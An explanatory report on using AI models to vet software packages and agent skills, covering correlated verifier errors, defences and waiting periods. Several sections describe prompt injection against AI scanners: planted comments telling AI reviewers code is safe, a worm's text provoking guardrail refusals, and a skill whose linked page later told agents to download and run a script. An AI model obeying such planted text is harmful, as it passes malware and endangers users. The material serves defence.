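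Whether a shared verifier or separate verifiers are better depends on what the malware does. A worm that needs only one victim to start spreading is less likely to succeed against a shared verifier. Separate verifiers are safer for an economy that can cope with ten simultaneous break-ins but not with 100. A shared verifier also lets attackers study a single system and use what they learn against every customer, but a single correction then protects all of them.

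Shared errors can also lead every gate to reject the same harmless package. Kim and colleagues simulated the equivalent problem in hiring, with firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for similar jobs. If 20 firms had ranked the applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm picked a language model at random to do the ranking, about 20% received none. Some of these applicants may have been poor candidates whom any sensible employer would reject, so the difference may not all be error. Still, if one gate rejects a harmless package, its author can't count on a gate that uses another company's model to accept it.

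### Verdicts copied from other verdicts

Verifiers can also share errors because one takes its answers from another. Antivirus companies had this problem well before language models. *On the way to better testing*, a Securelist article from the antivirus company Kaspersky, describes an experiment in which a German computer magazine made a harmless file, asked Kaspersky to flag it as malware and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged it.

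Kaspersky then repeated the experiment for a press event in early 2010. It made 20 harmless files, added false detections for ten of them and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal several times. Within ten days, up to 14 other companies flagged the ten files. Kaspersky attributed some of these flags to overcautious detection rules, but considered it obvious that companies were also influenced by each other's verdicts. Kaspersky doesn't report how many of the other ten files were flagged, so it is hard to tell how much was copying.

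WeLiveSecurity's *kaspersky virus total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), published by the rival company ESET, objected to the demonstration. In an online scanner, several of the companies had flagged only one or two of the files, and one had called them merely suspicious. ESET thought the real problem was that companies and testers accepted labels without checking them. It also mentioned a report that at least two products later flagged another harmless program, apparently because it was built with the same compiler and settings as the original files. If the false labels caused this, the error had spread from those files to software that resembled them.

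Product tests gave companies a reason to copy each other's detections. Testers had too many files to examine, so they often treated a file as malware when several scanners flagged it. ESET cites a test in which four flags were enough. A company that correctly passed a harmless file that others had flagged could lose points for missing malware, and copying the others would improve its score. In *Cascading false positives*, a joint article on Securelist, analysts from the two companies agreed that such errors seriously bias comparative tests and recommended smaller collections of properly checked files.

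Copying also makes agreement look stronger than it is. If one company examines a file and 14 others repeat its verdict, VirusTotal will list 15 detections based on one company's judgement. A verifier that uses that number as evidence, as an AI model easily could, may treat the detections as 15 separate opinions.

A gate that reuses a stored verdict for an identical file makes one decision, however many people install the file, so the accumulation formula should count it once. But stored verdicts can go out of date. In the ClawHub dataset, 233 skills had a VirusTotal status of "stale", and Koc and colleagues counted these as unflagged in their statistics. That is reasonable in a study of agreement, but a gate that did the same would pass skills whose results were out of date.

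Training one model on another's verdicts, as Helsing proposes for its filter, can also spread errors, although the student model doesn't have to inherit all of them. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on the answers of smaller, specialised ones in 15 language tasks. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above their teachers' 79.2%. Training on correct answers would have raised it to 86.3%. Students gained most when they and their teachers initially made different mistakes, which suggests that a student much like its teacher will learn little and keep the errors they share.

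Models that grade other models' answers have a related bias. Kim and colleagues found that a model using its own answers as the key gives too much credit to less accurate models, because it accepts the wrong answers they share, and too little credit to more accurate ones. In Goel and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model had done better on a version of the questions with known answers. An operator that uses its current verifier to assess a replacement could therefore reject a better model because its answers differ from the current verifier's.

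Circular labels can enter a test collection less visibly. *MalSkillBench* (2026) contains 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. The harmless ones are the most downloaded skills on ClawHub, and the researchers considered them safe because they had passed ClawHub's screening. That screening used VirusTotal, which is also one of the tools compared, so VirusTotal's false reject rate on these skills may look lower than it should.

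The malicious labels in *MalSkillBench* have firmer support. The researchers had a language model write 3,214 of the skills, then ran each one in a sandbox. When the harm was in code, they could usually confirm it from the record of files opened and addresses contacted. Attacks through written instructions leave no such record, so those labels depend mainly on GPT-5.4-mini's judgment. The researchers chose a different model from the one that wrote the skills, and two people who checked a sample of 300 agreed that all were malicious. That check makes it unlikely that many labels are wrong, but it can't reveal attacks that GPT-5.4-mini missed, because those never entered the collection.

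A scanner may also score higher on a test that includes material related to its own development. In *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a separate collection, SkillFortify's overall score fell from 0.349 to 0.254 when the researchers left out a source connected with the scanner's own benchmark. They caution that this drop doesn't prove the scanner had memorised the samples.

AI agents can act directly on a wrong verdict. Holzbauer and colleagues note that agents might find skills on their own, for example on Moltbook, a discussion site for bots. An agent that installs anything marked "safe" adds no check of its own. Even if it reads the skill first, this may not be an independent check, because the agent could run on the same model as the verifier or simply defer to the verdict. Agents can also install many more skills than a person would. At 50 new skills a day, an agent would install 10,000 in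 under seven months. With the base rate and miss rate used above, it would then have an 18% chance of having installed a malicious one.

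## How the inspected software can influence the model that inspects it

One of the agent skills described in VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) ends with a message that claims the skill has passed an audit and tells AI scanners to mark it as safe. VirusTotal counted the skill as malicious despite this message. The skill posed as a tool for finding hidden instructions in an agent's memory, but it contained a hidden instruction that told the agent to add a line naming the attacker to every reply.

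A message like this can reach the verifier because the author of an artefact writes much of the evidence about it: the code, comments, file and function names, and description. The evidence builder extracts what the model will see, but only from what the author supplied.

According to *Hidden in the Comments* (2026), untrusted code is normally passive material for a scanner to examine, but a model can act on instructions inside it. Measuring instruments don't have quite the same problem. A stone hidden in a bag of flour will make scales overstate the amount of flour, but writing "two kilos" on the bag has no effect on them. A language model reads what is written about the software as well as examining the code, so that text can influence its judgment.

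Attackers could fool malware classifiers before language models existed. Researchers showed that small changes to a file's bytes, or harmless content added to the file, could alter what a classifier measured and change its score without changing what the program did. Language models can be fooled in the same way, and also by text in the software that argues it is safe.

Software can influence the model that inspects it partly because the model receives its instructions and the software in the same input. A typical scanner tells the model to act as a malware analyst and then pastes in the file. David Cohen (2026) of the security company JFrog explains in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* that the model reads all of this as one run of text and can't reliably tell where the operator's instructions end and the file begins. Text that exploits this is called prompt injection.

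### Obeying, believing and refusing

Inspected software can contain text that the model treats as an instruction. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malware Manipulates AI Detection in Latest npm Package Breach* describes an npm package, posing as a version of a well-known code-checking tool, with text telling AI scanners to forget everything they knew and assuring them that its code was legitimate. If the verifier is an agent, following such instructions can lead it to take harmful actions as well as give a wrong verdict. *When Binaries Talk Back* (2026) cites experiments with GPT-4o in which planted text made single agents run an attacker's code in 2% to 4% of attempts, but succeeded in 72% to 80% of attempts against Magentic-One, a system of several cooperating agents. GPT-4o is an old model, so current rates may be very different, but a verifier still shouldn't have powers it doesn't need.

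A model can also be misled by a false account of what the software is for, even while following its operator's instructions. Agent skills are particularly open to this. Of the 35,878 skills that VirusTotal analysed, 6,637 were malicious, and 62% of those contained no malicious code, only harmful instructions in plain language. When a skill includes an instruction to send a file to an outside address, the verifier has to judge whether this is a backup or a theft, and the skill's author wrote the explanation of its purpose.

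Cloudflare runs small programs called Workers for its customers. In March 2026, it found some with comments that repeatedly told AI reviewers the code was harmless. For Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026), researchers added similar comments to 100 Workers already known to be malicious or abusive and gave them to seven unnamed models. The table shows the results for one version of the test.

| Model | Flagged without assurances | Flagged with assurances |
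|---|---|---|
| **Frontier model 1** | 67% | 67% |
| **Frontier model 2** | 61% | 64% |
| **Frontier model 3** | 62% | 67% |
| **Cheaper model 1** | 90% | 67% |
| **Cheaper model 2** | 65% | 75% |
| **Cheaper model 3** | 72% | 67% |
| **Cheaper model 4** | 59% | 65% |

The average hardly changed, because four models became more suspicious and two less so. But the model that did best on the original files got worse by the most, so an operator who chose a verifier by ordinary test results would have picked the one easiest to mislead. Cloudflare reports a lower average, 53%, for one group of altered files, but those were probably mostly large files, which the models often misjudged even without assurances. The test included no harmless Workers, so it can't show whether the extra suspicion would also have led to more false rejects.

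Assurances in the code don't always change the model's verdict. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) cites a study by Thornton in which comments claiming that somebody had already audited the code made no significant difference to the verdicts of eight code-review models.

A model may also give no verdict. In June 2026, JFrog found a sample of the Shai-Hulud worm that began with text meant to make an AI model refuse to read on. The text resembled material that models are supposed to reject, so it set off the guardrail, a separate safety layer that can cut off a model's answer. The text included no argument that the file was safe.

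Cohen gave the file to several models through chatbots, programming interfaces, a coding agent and a local installation. Claude's guardrail blocked the analysis every time, while Gemini's blocked it through the programming interface but not in the chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local Qwen model read the whole file and identified both the planted text and the malware. In the blocked cases, the model had often begun to describe the suspicious code before the guardrail replaced its answer with a refusal. These results depend on settings that the companies can change, but they show that a capable model is not enough if a guardrail keeps its findings from reaching the gate.

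### Separating facts from claims

One defence is to give the model facts and claims separately. Ordinary programs can establish some facts, such as which files the software opened in a sandbox, which addresses it contacted and whether its signature is valid. The author's description, comments and choice of names are claims. The evidence builder can check some of these claims and label each one verified, unverified or contradicted, so that the model doesn't have to judge a company's name by how convincing it looks. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) proposes such labels. It found that models differed greatly in how easily a file's false account of itself misled them. A warning to distrust such claims roughly halved the wrong verdicts of the most easily misled model but did not eliminate them.

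The odds formula shows how little an unverified claim should count. Suppose a package reads stored passwords and its description gives an innocent reason. If 80% of both the honest and the malicious packages that read passwords come with such a reason, the explanation doesn't change the odds that the package is malicious. Now suppose 50% of the honest packages have a valid signature from an established company, but only 1% of the malicious ones do. A signature then divides the odds by 50. These figures are invented, but a signature is stronger evidence because it requires access to a key, while anyone can write an explanation.

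VirusTotal's AI scanner, Code Insight, is already intended to summarise what a skill does rather than what its author claims it does, according to *From Automation to Infection* (VirusTotal, 2026). For example, no antivirus engine flagged a supposed Yahoo Finance skill that contained almost no code, but Code Insight identified instructions for users to download and run a program from an untrusted source.

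Some claims can't be checked this way, such as a claim that the user wants a program to send files to a server. But a verifier can't ignore the author's explanations either, because, as Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) points out, legitimate skills sometimes do things that look malicious until their authors explain why. An operator could let the verifier use unverified claims to find things worth checking, but not to dismiss a suspicious finding. Honest authors whose explanations nobody can check would then face more false rejections or longer waits for human review.

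Cloudflare recommends removing comments and replacing the author's variable names with neutral ones before the model reads a program. This works for ordinary code because comments don't affect what the code does, but it doesn't work for agent skills, because an agent may act on any of the text, including text that a person wouldn't see on a web page. VirusTotal therefore recommends examining the raw file and cleaning up characters that could conceal instructions before passing the file to a model.

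### Signatures and origin

An ordinary program can use a digital signature to check that the holder of a particular key approved a file's exact bytes. This check should run outside the model, because a file can contain text that falsely claims it is signed. The program then passes the result to the model or to the rule that acts on the model's verdict.

A valid signature on one file doesn't show that the rest of the bundle is safe. In November 2026, ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* described skills that bundled a genuine, validly signed program with a malicious file. AIR Security, the security company that investigated the campaign, counted 487 public code repositories that still contained the bundle. One of the skills was listed on Skills.sh with three passing security audits. A gate therefore needs to check every file that can run and how the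 files work together.

The publisher's history is also evidence that the author can't change by editing the artefact. By February 2026, VirusTotal had analysed 314 skills from a single ClawHub user and found all of them malicious. A record of the first few would have been good reason to hold the rest, whatever their descriptions. But an attacker can open a new account, which has no history, just like an honest newcomer's, or take over an established one. In the campaign that AIR Security investigated, 20 of the 487 repositories belonged to real developers, and the attacker had used a stolen access token to add the malicious bundle. Trail of Bits advises organisations to control who may introduce or update skills, instead of leaving that decision to a scanner.

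### Isolating the file's text

Operators can make the model less likely to obey instructions in a file by marking the file's text as untrusted and telling the model to analyse it, not act on it. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* reports that one such technique, spotlighting, cut the success rate of attacks from over 50% to below 2% in a 2024 study. Spotlighting's inventors warned that an attacker who knew a fixed marking could imitate it. Marking also does nothing about a false claim that contains no instruction, because the model can correctly recognise the claim as part of the file and still believe it.

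Filters that search for planted instructions have the same limit. DataSentinel gives a model a test instruction along with the untrusted text and raises an alarm if the text makes the model abandon that instruction. A false description of a program's purpose wouldn't set it off. Filters also miss some planted instructions. *When Binaries Talk Back* cites experiments by Crawford and colleagues in which a filter caught all 20 attacks in lists of text extracted from programs, but only 15 of 24 in decompiled code. When the attacks were adapted to the filter, 13 of 20 got past it, so testing with fixed attacks can overstate how well a filter would work against a deliberate opponent.

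Two other designs, CaMeL and FIDES, rely less on the model's ability to resist manipulation. They track where each piece of information came from and stop untrusted data from controlling what the system does. A verifier built this way could read a hostile file without letting it choose which tools to run or where to send data. This protects the operator's systems better than it protects the verdict. Because the verdict has to depend on the file, a persuasive false account in the file can still affect it.

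Cohen recommends treating any attempt to manipulate a scanner as a warning sign, whatever the model concludes, since few ordinary programs have any reason to include text addressed to a reviewer. But a simple search for manipulative phrases will also flag software that quotes them as a warning. *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) reports that the company Workloft ran NVIDIA's SkillSpector, with its language model switched off, on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. None of the 276 serious findings pointed to malware, and 269 were false alarms. Some of the false alarms came from skills that quoted an attacker's phrase to tell the agent to ignore it. The same scanner blocked nine of ten malicious skills that Workloft had planted, so its warnings were useful but not reliable enough to reject software without a further check.

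### When there is no usable verdict

If the model refuses, crashes, runs out of time or reads only part of a file, the gate should not admit the software. Security Boulevard (2026) recommends sending a file that a scanner refuses to analyse for further examination and never clearing it. A program that checks only for the word "malicious" in the model's answer will treat a refusal as a verdict that the software is safe.

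Open VSX, a registry of extensions for code editors, made a similar mistake, though no AI model's refusal was involved. The security company Koi found that the registry's new gate used the same value for "there is nothing to scan" and "the scan failed". When the scanners failed under heavy load, the gate could let extensions through unexamined. According to The Hacker News (2026), anyone with a free publisher account could reliably cause this. Open VSX released a fix on 11 February 2026, three days after Koi reported the flaw. Koi advises recording failure as a separate state, so that a gate can treat it differently from a completed scan.

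The disruption caused by rejecting on failure depends on how often analysis fails. In the npm example, with 29,700 harmless and 300 malicious packages a day, if analysis failed for 1% of the harmless packages and attackers caused it to fail for 20% of the malicious ones, 297 harmless and 60 malicious packages would have no verdict. Admitting them all would let in the 60 malicious packages, while holding them all would delay 297 harmless ones, as many as the verifier wrongly flags in that example. About 17% of the held packages would be malicious, compared with 1% of all submissions, so a failed analysis would itself be a reason for suspicion.

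Human reviewers couldn't easily handle 357 extra packages a day, and an attacker could submit more just to lengthen the queue. Other tools can reduce the work. Pattern searches, code parsing and behavioural rules still work on files designed to provoke a refusal, according to an analysis by the security company Socket, quoted in both *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) and SC Media. One clue in JFrog's sample could be detected without AI. The package ran a script during installation, although it supposedly contained only type definitions, which describe data and don't need to run anything.

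The gate can also try another model, since several models read JFrog's sample without difficulty. Its operators should decide beforehand which model comes next and which verdict counts, because a gate that kept trying models until one returned "safe" would give the attacker a new chance with each attempt.

### Recording confidence as well as verdicts

Text written by the software's author can lower the model's confidence without changing its verdict. Suppose a gate blocks software automatically when the model calls it malicious with at least 90% confidence, and otherwise sends it to a reviewer. If a misleading description lowers the confidence from 95% to 70%, the verdict is still "malicious", but the software now goes to a reviewer, who might be tired and release it. An operator who records only verdicts would not notice the description's effect.

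In its test, Cloudflare recorded each model's confidence and any answers that gave no usable verdict. In the most extreme versions, some frontier models returned garbled text or refusals instead of answers in the required format. Cloudflare left malformed answers out of some of its detection rates. That makes sense for comparing the models' judgements, but an operator needs to count these answers because every file that reaches the gate needs a decision.

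An operator could measure the effect of an author's claims by running the verifier several times with the claims and several times without them, then comparing the verdicts and confidence figures. The repetition is necessary because results also vary by chance. The confidence figures are useful for this comparison even if they aren't accurate probabilities, as long as the model uses them consistently.

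If the model's verdict changes a lot when it can read the author's description, the verdict depends on the author's word. This doesn't prove that the author is dishonest, because a truthful explanation should also make unusual code look less suspicious. If a package looks safe only when the model can read its description, the gate can hold it until someone checks the description against evidence from another source.

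## What a verdict leaves uncovered, and how to limit the harm when it is wrong

Even a verifier that ignores every misleading description can judge only the files it receives, as they are at that moment. In June 2026 the security company AIR reported testing what can happen afterwards. It had made an agent skill that offered to build web pages with Stitch, Google's design tool. The skill's files contained nothing harmful, but they included an instruction to follow the setup steps on a web page that AIR controlled. At first that page led to Google's real documentation, and every scanner AIR tried rated the skill safe, including Cisco's, NVIDIA's and those used by Skills.sh. After many people had installed the skill, AIR changed the page to include instructions for agents to download and run a script.

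The script sent AIR only the user's email address. AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts, but The Hacker News (2026) points out that these figures come from AIR alone and that the company was launching its own skills marketplace. AIR had also advertised the skill on Instagram and got it accepted into a GitHub collection with about 36,000 stars, so users had more than the scanners' verdicts to reassure them. Other researchers have independently demonstrated the same weakness.

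A stricter scanner could have flagged the link, since Anthropic's documentation already warns that outside pages can change after someone vets a skill. But such links are common. SiliconANGLE reports that AIR counted more than 17,800 public AI add-ons, with 6.7 million installations, that took instructions from unverified outside sources. AIR sells a vetting platform, so it benefits from alarming numbers. If the count is roughly right, though, rejecting every such add-on would block many harmless ones.

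### What can change after the verdict

The most common gap is that a verdict on version 1.2.0 of a package doesn't cover 1.2.1, even if only one line has changed. A developer who uses npm can ask for version 1.2.0 or any later compatible version, and npm then installs the newest release below 2.0.0. The same project can therefore end up with different packages on different days (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025, *Pinning Is Futile*).

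Software can also behave differently without changing, because it can check the date or its location before it acts. In 2022 the maintainer of the npm package node-ipc released a version that overwrote files on computers that appeared to be in Russia or Belarus. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) lists this release among cases in which legitimate maintainers released destructive updates as a protest. A sandbox in another country could have run that version without recording any damage.

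Two skills that are each harmless can do harm when an agent has both. Suppose one skill lets an agent read its user's private notes and another lets it post to a website. Each does what its author promises, so a verifier that examines them separately should pass both. But an agent with both skills can publish the notes, perhaps by following instructions on a web page. A user with 50 skills has 1,225 pairs of them, and a registry can't predict at upload which skills a user will install together. A gate on the user's machine could check the combination, but it would have to check again after every new installation.

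### Running the files that the verifier judged

A gate can store the hash of each artefact with its verdict and have the user's machine recompute the hash before installation. If the two differ, the verdict doesn't apply. This catches files swapped or damaged after the check. It would not have helped with AIR's skill, whose files stayed the same. For that, the gate would have had to give agents a stored copy of the outside page or stop them from fetching the page.

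Pinning means asking for one exact version of a package. It is a weaker guarantee than a hash, because one version on PyPI can include several files, and the publisher may add another after the verifier's check. PyPI limits this by freezing releases after fourteen days, according to blog.stephane-robert.info.

Developers often pin only the packages they chose themselves, which leaves those packages' own dependencies free to change. In a simulation of a year of npm updates, He and colleagues found that this kind of pinning increased exposure to malicious updates in projects with 498 or more dependencies, which made up 26% of the GitHub repositories in their data. They attribute this to how npm chooses versions. It tries to install one copy of a package that works for everything that needs it. A pin can make that impossible, so npm installs extra copies, which probably bring in more packages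 that can change.

A lock file avoids the problem by recording the exact version of every package in a project, including indirect dependencies. But projects that use a package don't inherit its lock file, and developers let in new versions whenever they regenerate their own. In another simulation, pinning the dependencies of 100 carefully chosen packages reduced the average spread of malicious updates across npm by nearly 30%. The reduction could reach 75% if npm let packages pass on all their pinned versions.

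Pins and hashes can't help with a new version that nobody has judged, but checking its origin can. Many packages come with an attestation, a signed record of where and how they were built. If a package's earlier releases had one and the newest doesn't, an attacker may have uploaded it by another route. Origin checks can also have flaws. npm used to match the name of a package's source repository but not its permanent ID, so an outsider could claim an abandoned name and publish as the original project. Rojas (2026), in *A 16-year-old default flipped off on July 8*, reports that a scan found more than 1,500 vulnerable packages, and that GitHub now cancels unvalidated links between packages and publishers after 48 hours.

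An attacker who controls a project's build system can produce malware with a valid signature. A commenter quoted in InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* raised this objection to proposals that npm adopt author signing. npm's staged publishing, available since May 2026, makes this attack harder by holding a release until a maintainer approves it with a second factor. Maintainers have to opt in, and InfoQ describes adoption as uneven.

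An operator may also learn from a re-scan, such as ClawHub's daily ones, or from a researcher's report that an old verdict was wrong. Withdrawing the verdict and removing the package from the registry protects new users but leaves existing copies in place. Dependabot's malware alerts partly address this by checking the packages a project already uses against GitHub's list of known malware. Malware may already have stolen access keys, so in June 2026 GitHub gave companies a tool that cancels all of a user's keys at once. Removal can also be slow. OpenSourceMalware claims that npm still contains thousands of malicious packages that credible researchers have reported.

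### Isolation and permissions

Isolation limits what software can reach when it runs, so a false accept does less damage. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) advises developers to work inside a virtual machine or a container, which keeps programs apart from the rest of the computer. It also recommends access keys that expire, so that a stolen key soon stops working. Damage can be limited further by giving each program only the permissions it needs. The csv-summarizer skill, for example, needs only one spreadsheet. If an agent runs it without the machine's environment variables, the skill cannot print the passwords stored in them, whatever the scanners concluded about it.

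Isolation can reduce harm more than a better verifier can. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one submission in 10,000 is malicious and the gate misses 20% of malware. A company that installs 10,000 packages then admits 0.2 malicious ones on average. Using invented costs, suppose each malicious package costs $500,000 if it can reach the company's passwords and customer data. Suppose also that isolation confines 95% of malicious packages, which cost $10,000 each to clean up, while 5% escape and cost the full $500,000. The average harm per admitted malicious package then falls from $500,000 to 0.95 × $10,000 + 0.05 × $500,000, or $34,500.

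| | Malicious packages admitted, on average | Average harm from each | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20% miss rate, no isolation** | 0.2 | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| **10% miss rate, no isolation** | 0.1 | $500,000 | $50,000 |
| **20% miss rate, isolation** | 0.2 | $34,500 | $6,900 |
| **10% miss rate, isolation** | 0.1 | $34,500 | $3,450 |

Without isolation, the verifier's miss rate would have to fall from 20% to about 1.4% to bring the loss down to $6,900. Isolation saves $93,100, so it is worthwhile if it costs less than about $9 per package in computing and lost time. But this saving depends heavily on how often malware escapes isolation. If half of it escaped, the expected loss would be $51,000, and isolation would save about as much as halving the miss rate.

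By reducing A, the harm from admitting malware, isolation also raises the earlier threshold for the probability of malice, R/(R + A). If rejecting a harmless package costs $500, the threshold is 0.1% without isolation and 1.4% with it, so the gate can admit packages with a higher probability of malice and reject fewer harmless ones.

Some software can't do its job in isolation. A backup program, for example, has to read files and send them elsewhere, so a malicious one could steal every file without exceeding its permissions. Restricting the addresses it may contact would help, but some platforms don't fully support this yet. The network firewall for GitHub's build service is in technical preview and logs outgoing traffic but doesn't yet block it.

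### Install scripts

For sixteen years, npm let packages run scripts during installation, before a developer had used any of their code. Attackers liked these scripts because machines that build software often hold valuable access keys. Version 12 of npm, which GitHub released in July 2026, runs them only if the developer allows it. It also blocks packages from Git repositories or web addresses instead of a registry, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). This closes one way for unreviewed code to arrive after a check.

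Some packages need their scripts, for example to compile code for a particular computer. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that developers can list the scripts awaiting approval, allow those they trust and save these choices with the project. npm 12 skips unapproved scripts with a warning and completes the installation, so a package that needs them may not work. A developer in a hurry could approve everything on the list and be no safer than before.

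The new default also does not stop harmful code in the package itself, which runs when a program loads the package. The default removes most of the danger on a build machine that installs a package but never runs it, but on a developer's laptop it may only delay the theft until a program loads the package.

### GitHub's package firewall

The rules of GitHub's package firewall can cover known vulnerabilities and missing attestations, as well as a minimum age and malware reports. The Hacker News' *GitHub Launches npm Firewall to Block Malicious Packages Before Installation* (2026) also lists install scripts. A firewall that handles all the company's downloads also covers packages that a developer installs outside a project, where the project's settings don't apply.

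The preview that GitHub opened in October 2026 is only for enterprise customers. It protects only machines that the customer has configured to download through the firewall, and so far it supports only npm packages. It would not have stopped the malicious agent-framework releases, which were on PyPI.

*Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes a similar gate that covers both registries and blocks new releases for seven days. It refused 71 downloads in its first twelve days. Those Jurković checked were normal releases of well-known packages. These false rejects did little harm, since developers could usually carry on with the previous version.

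### The argument over waiting periods

GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* defends Dependabot's three-day delay with examples such as the September 2025 attack in which malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other npm packages were published. Together, these packages had more than 2 billion downloads a week. npm removed the malicious versions after roughly two hours, so even a one-day wait would have been enough to avoid them. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that William Woodruff, who argued for waiting periods in November 2025, examined ten attacks and found that eight had windows of opportunity shorter than a week.

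If a week's wait stopped 80% of attacks, the expected loss in the example without isolation would fall from $100,000 to $20,000. The 80% figure is probably too high. Woodruff chose prominent attacks, and GitHub's review of 21 incidents used widely reported ones. Neither list can include malware that nobody has found yet, and the npm campaign that Arghire described had been running since 2023. GitHub accepts that waiting does little against a backdoor that stays dormant. Attackers patient enough to outlast a wait may also be better at escaping isolation, so multiplying the effects of the two measures could overstate their combined savings.

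A waiting period also needs a release date that the publisher can't falsify. *Composer 2.11 Cooldown Policy* (Shocm, 2026) explains that Composer, the package manager for PHP, introduced waiting periods later than its other safety rules because its existing dates came from information that publishers control. An attacker could have made a new release look old. *Cool down before you install* (Shibata, 2026) reports that Ruby's waiting period uses a date from the registry but lets through any release without one.

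The main drawback of a cooldown is that fixes arrive later. Dependabot exempts security updates, but it recognises one only after somebody has published an advisory about the flaw. A fix released before the advisory waits like any other release, and attackers can study it in the meantime to find the flaw in the old version. A reader replying to Brockmeier (2026), in *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*, noted that language models have made this analysis much quicker.

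A short delay matters more for projects that would otherwise update promptly. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) measured how long projects using Maven, a system for Java software, took to adopt security releases. The median was about 111 days for projects with no sign of Dependabot and 10 days for those that had set up its regular version updates. Waiting three more days would add almost a third to the median for projects with those updates, but would make little difference to projects without Dependabot.

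Cal Paterson objects that waiting works by "free-riding on the pain and suffering of others". Paterson argues in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* (2026) that people who install new releases immediately are unpaid testers, and that everyone else is safe only because attackers hit those people first. That would mean waiting fails if everyone does it, since nobody would be left to discover the attack. Woodruff replied that the discoveries come largely from security companies, which have a financial reason to examine releases quickly, and that some people will always want the newest version.

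Woodruff's reply is convincing for malware that a scanner can recognise, because scanning doesn't require a victim. It is weaker for harm that appears only in real use, such as damage limited to one country. If everyone waited a week, people would start to notice such harm a week later. Not everyone waits yet. Tanaka and colleagues studied 1,462 popular GitHub repositories that used Dependabot, and only 135 had adopted a waiting period by the end of April 2026, before it became the default. Most of the settings they examined set a seven-day wait.

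Paterson would prefer registries to hold every new release for a few days before distributing it. During that time, scanners and volunteers could examine the release, and maintainers would learn of releases they hadn't authorised. Developers would not have to configure anything. npm's scan before publication is a very short version of such a delay. Woodruff agreed that a queue would be better, but doubted that registries could easily take away instant publication now that authors are used to it.

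A queue would also need an exception that a malicious publisher could try to exploit, because urgent fixes can't wait. It would also slow down honest authors whose packages depend on one another. With a three-day queue, an author who had to update four such packages in turn could wait twelve days. One of Brockmeier's readers suggested delaying only automatic updates, so that anyone who asks for a new version by number gets it immediately.

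## Why the verifier itself has to be trusted

A waiting period gives scanners time to examine a release, but the scanners are also software, and most of their users have never examined them. A company could have a second verifier check the first, but then it would need a reason to trust the second. If a gate instead uses its verifier to check the verifier's own updates, a tampered version can approve a tampered successor.

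### A compiler that hides its own tampering

Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how a compiler could contain a secret way into a system that nobody would find in the compiler's source code. Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, did it in four steps:

1. He added code to the compiler that recognised Unix's login program and compiled it wrongly, so that it accepted a password of Thompson's as well as the user's own. Anyone who read the compiler's source code could still have noticed this.
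2. He added more code that recognised the compiler's own source code and inserted both additions whenever somebody compiled it.
3. He compiled this source code and installed the result as the official compiler.
4. He deleted both additions from the source code. The installed compiler put them back every time somebody used it to build a new version of the compiler.

From then on, people could not find the tampering by reading the source code or remove it by recompiling. Thompson concluded that people can't trust code they did not totally create themselves, no matter how thoroughly they check the source. According to Wheeler's *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), Thompson also tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it.

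Taken literally, Thompson's moral would rule out almost all software, including every AI verifier. Coffee (2004), in *Reflections on Thompsons Reflections*, drew the more practical lesson that people should treat important systems as untrustworthy and put independent limits on what they can do.

### Checking one compiler with another

Wheeler's paper gives a partial answer to Thompson. Let A be the suspect compiler in its runnable form, S its published source code and T a second compiler by other developers. The method, diverse double-compiling, works as follows:

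1. Compile S with A. If the output differs from A, the compiler can't reproduce itself, and somebody has to find out why before going on.
2. Compile S with T. The output is a new compiler, B. Its bytes differ from A's because T generates different code, but B should behave exactly as S prescribes.
3. Compile S with B, and compare the output with A. If the two files are identical, A contains nothing that is missing from S.

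The suspect compiler never runs in steps 2 and 3, so it can't put its hidden code back. If A contains such code, the files will differ. Wheeler demonstrated the method on tcc, a small C compiler, with the widely used gcc as T.

T can contain malicious code, as long as that code doesn't affect this comparison. To defeat the comparison, an attacker would have to tamper with both compilers in matching ways, which is especially unlikely if T is older than A. The method replaces trust in one compiler with a judgement that the two don't share the same tampering, so it doesn't end the regress. Similarly, a second verifier helps only if it catches malware the first one misses. A match doesn't show that S is harmless, but people can read S to find out.

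### Why the method does not carry over to a trained model

Operators could use diverse double-compiling on some of the ordinary programs around a model, such as the evidence builder. The model itself has no source code in the same sense. The nearest equivalent is its training data, training program and the random numbers used in training.

Wheeler's method requires a process that always gives the same output for the same input, but training spread over thousands of processors rarely produces exactly the same weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) twice. T also has no good equivalent. Two compilers should interpret S the same way because both follow the definition of the language, but no definition fixes what a model should learn from its data. Two untampered training programs will produce different models, so a difference is not evidence of tampering. Repeating the training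 of a leading model would also be very expensive, and suppliers seldom publish the data.

Even a perfect match would prove less for a model than it does for a compiler. It would show that the weights came from a particular dataset, but nobody can read billions of documents to check that none was planted to mislead the model.

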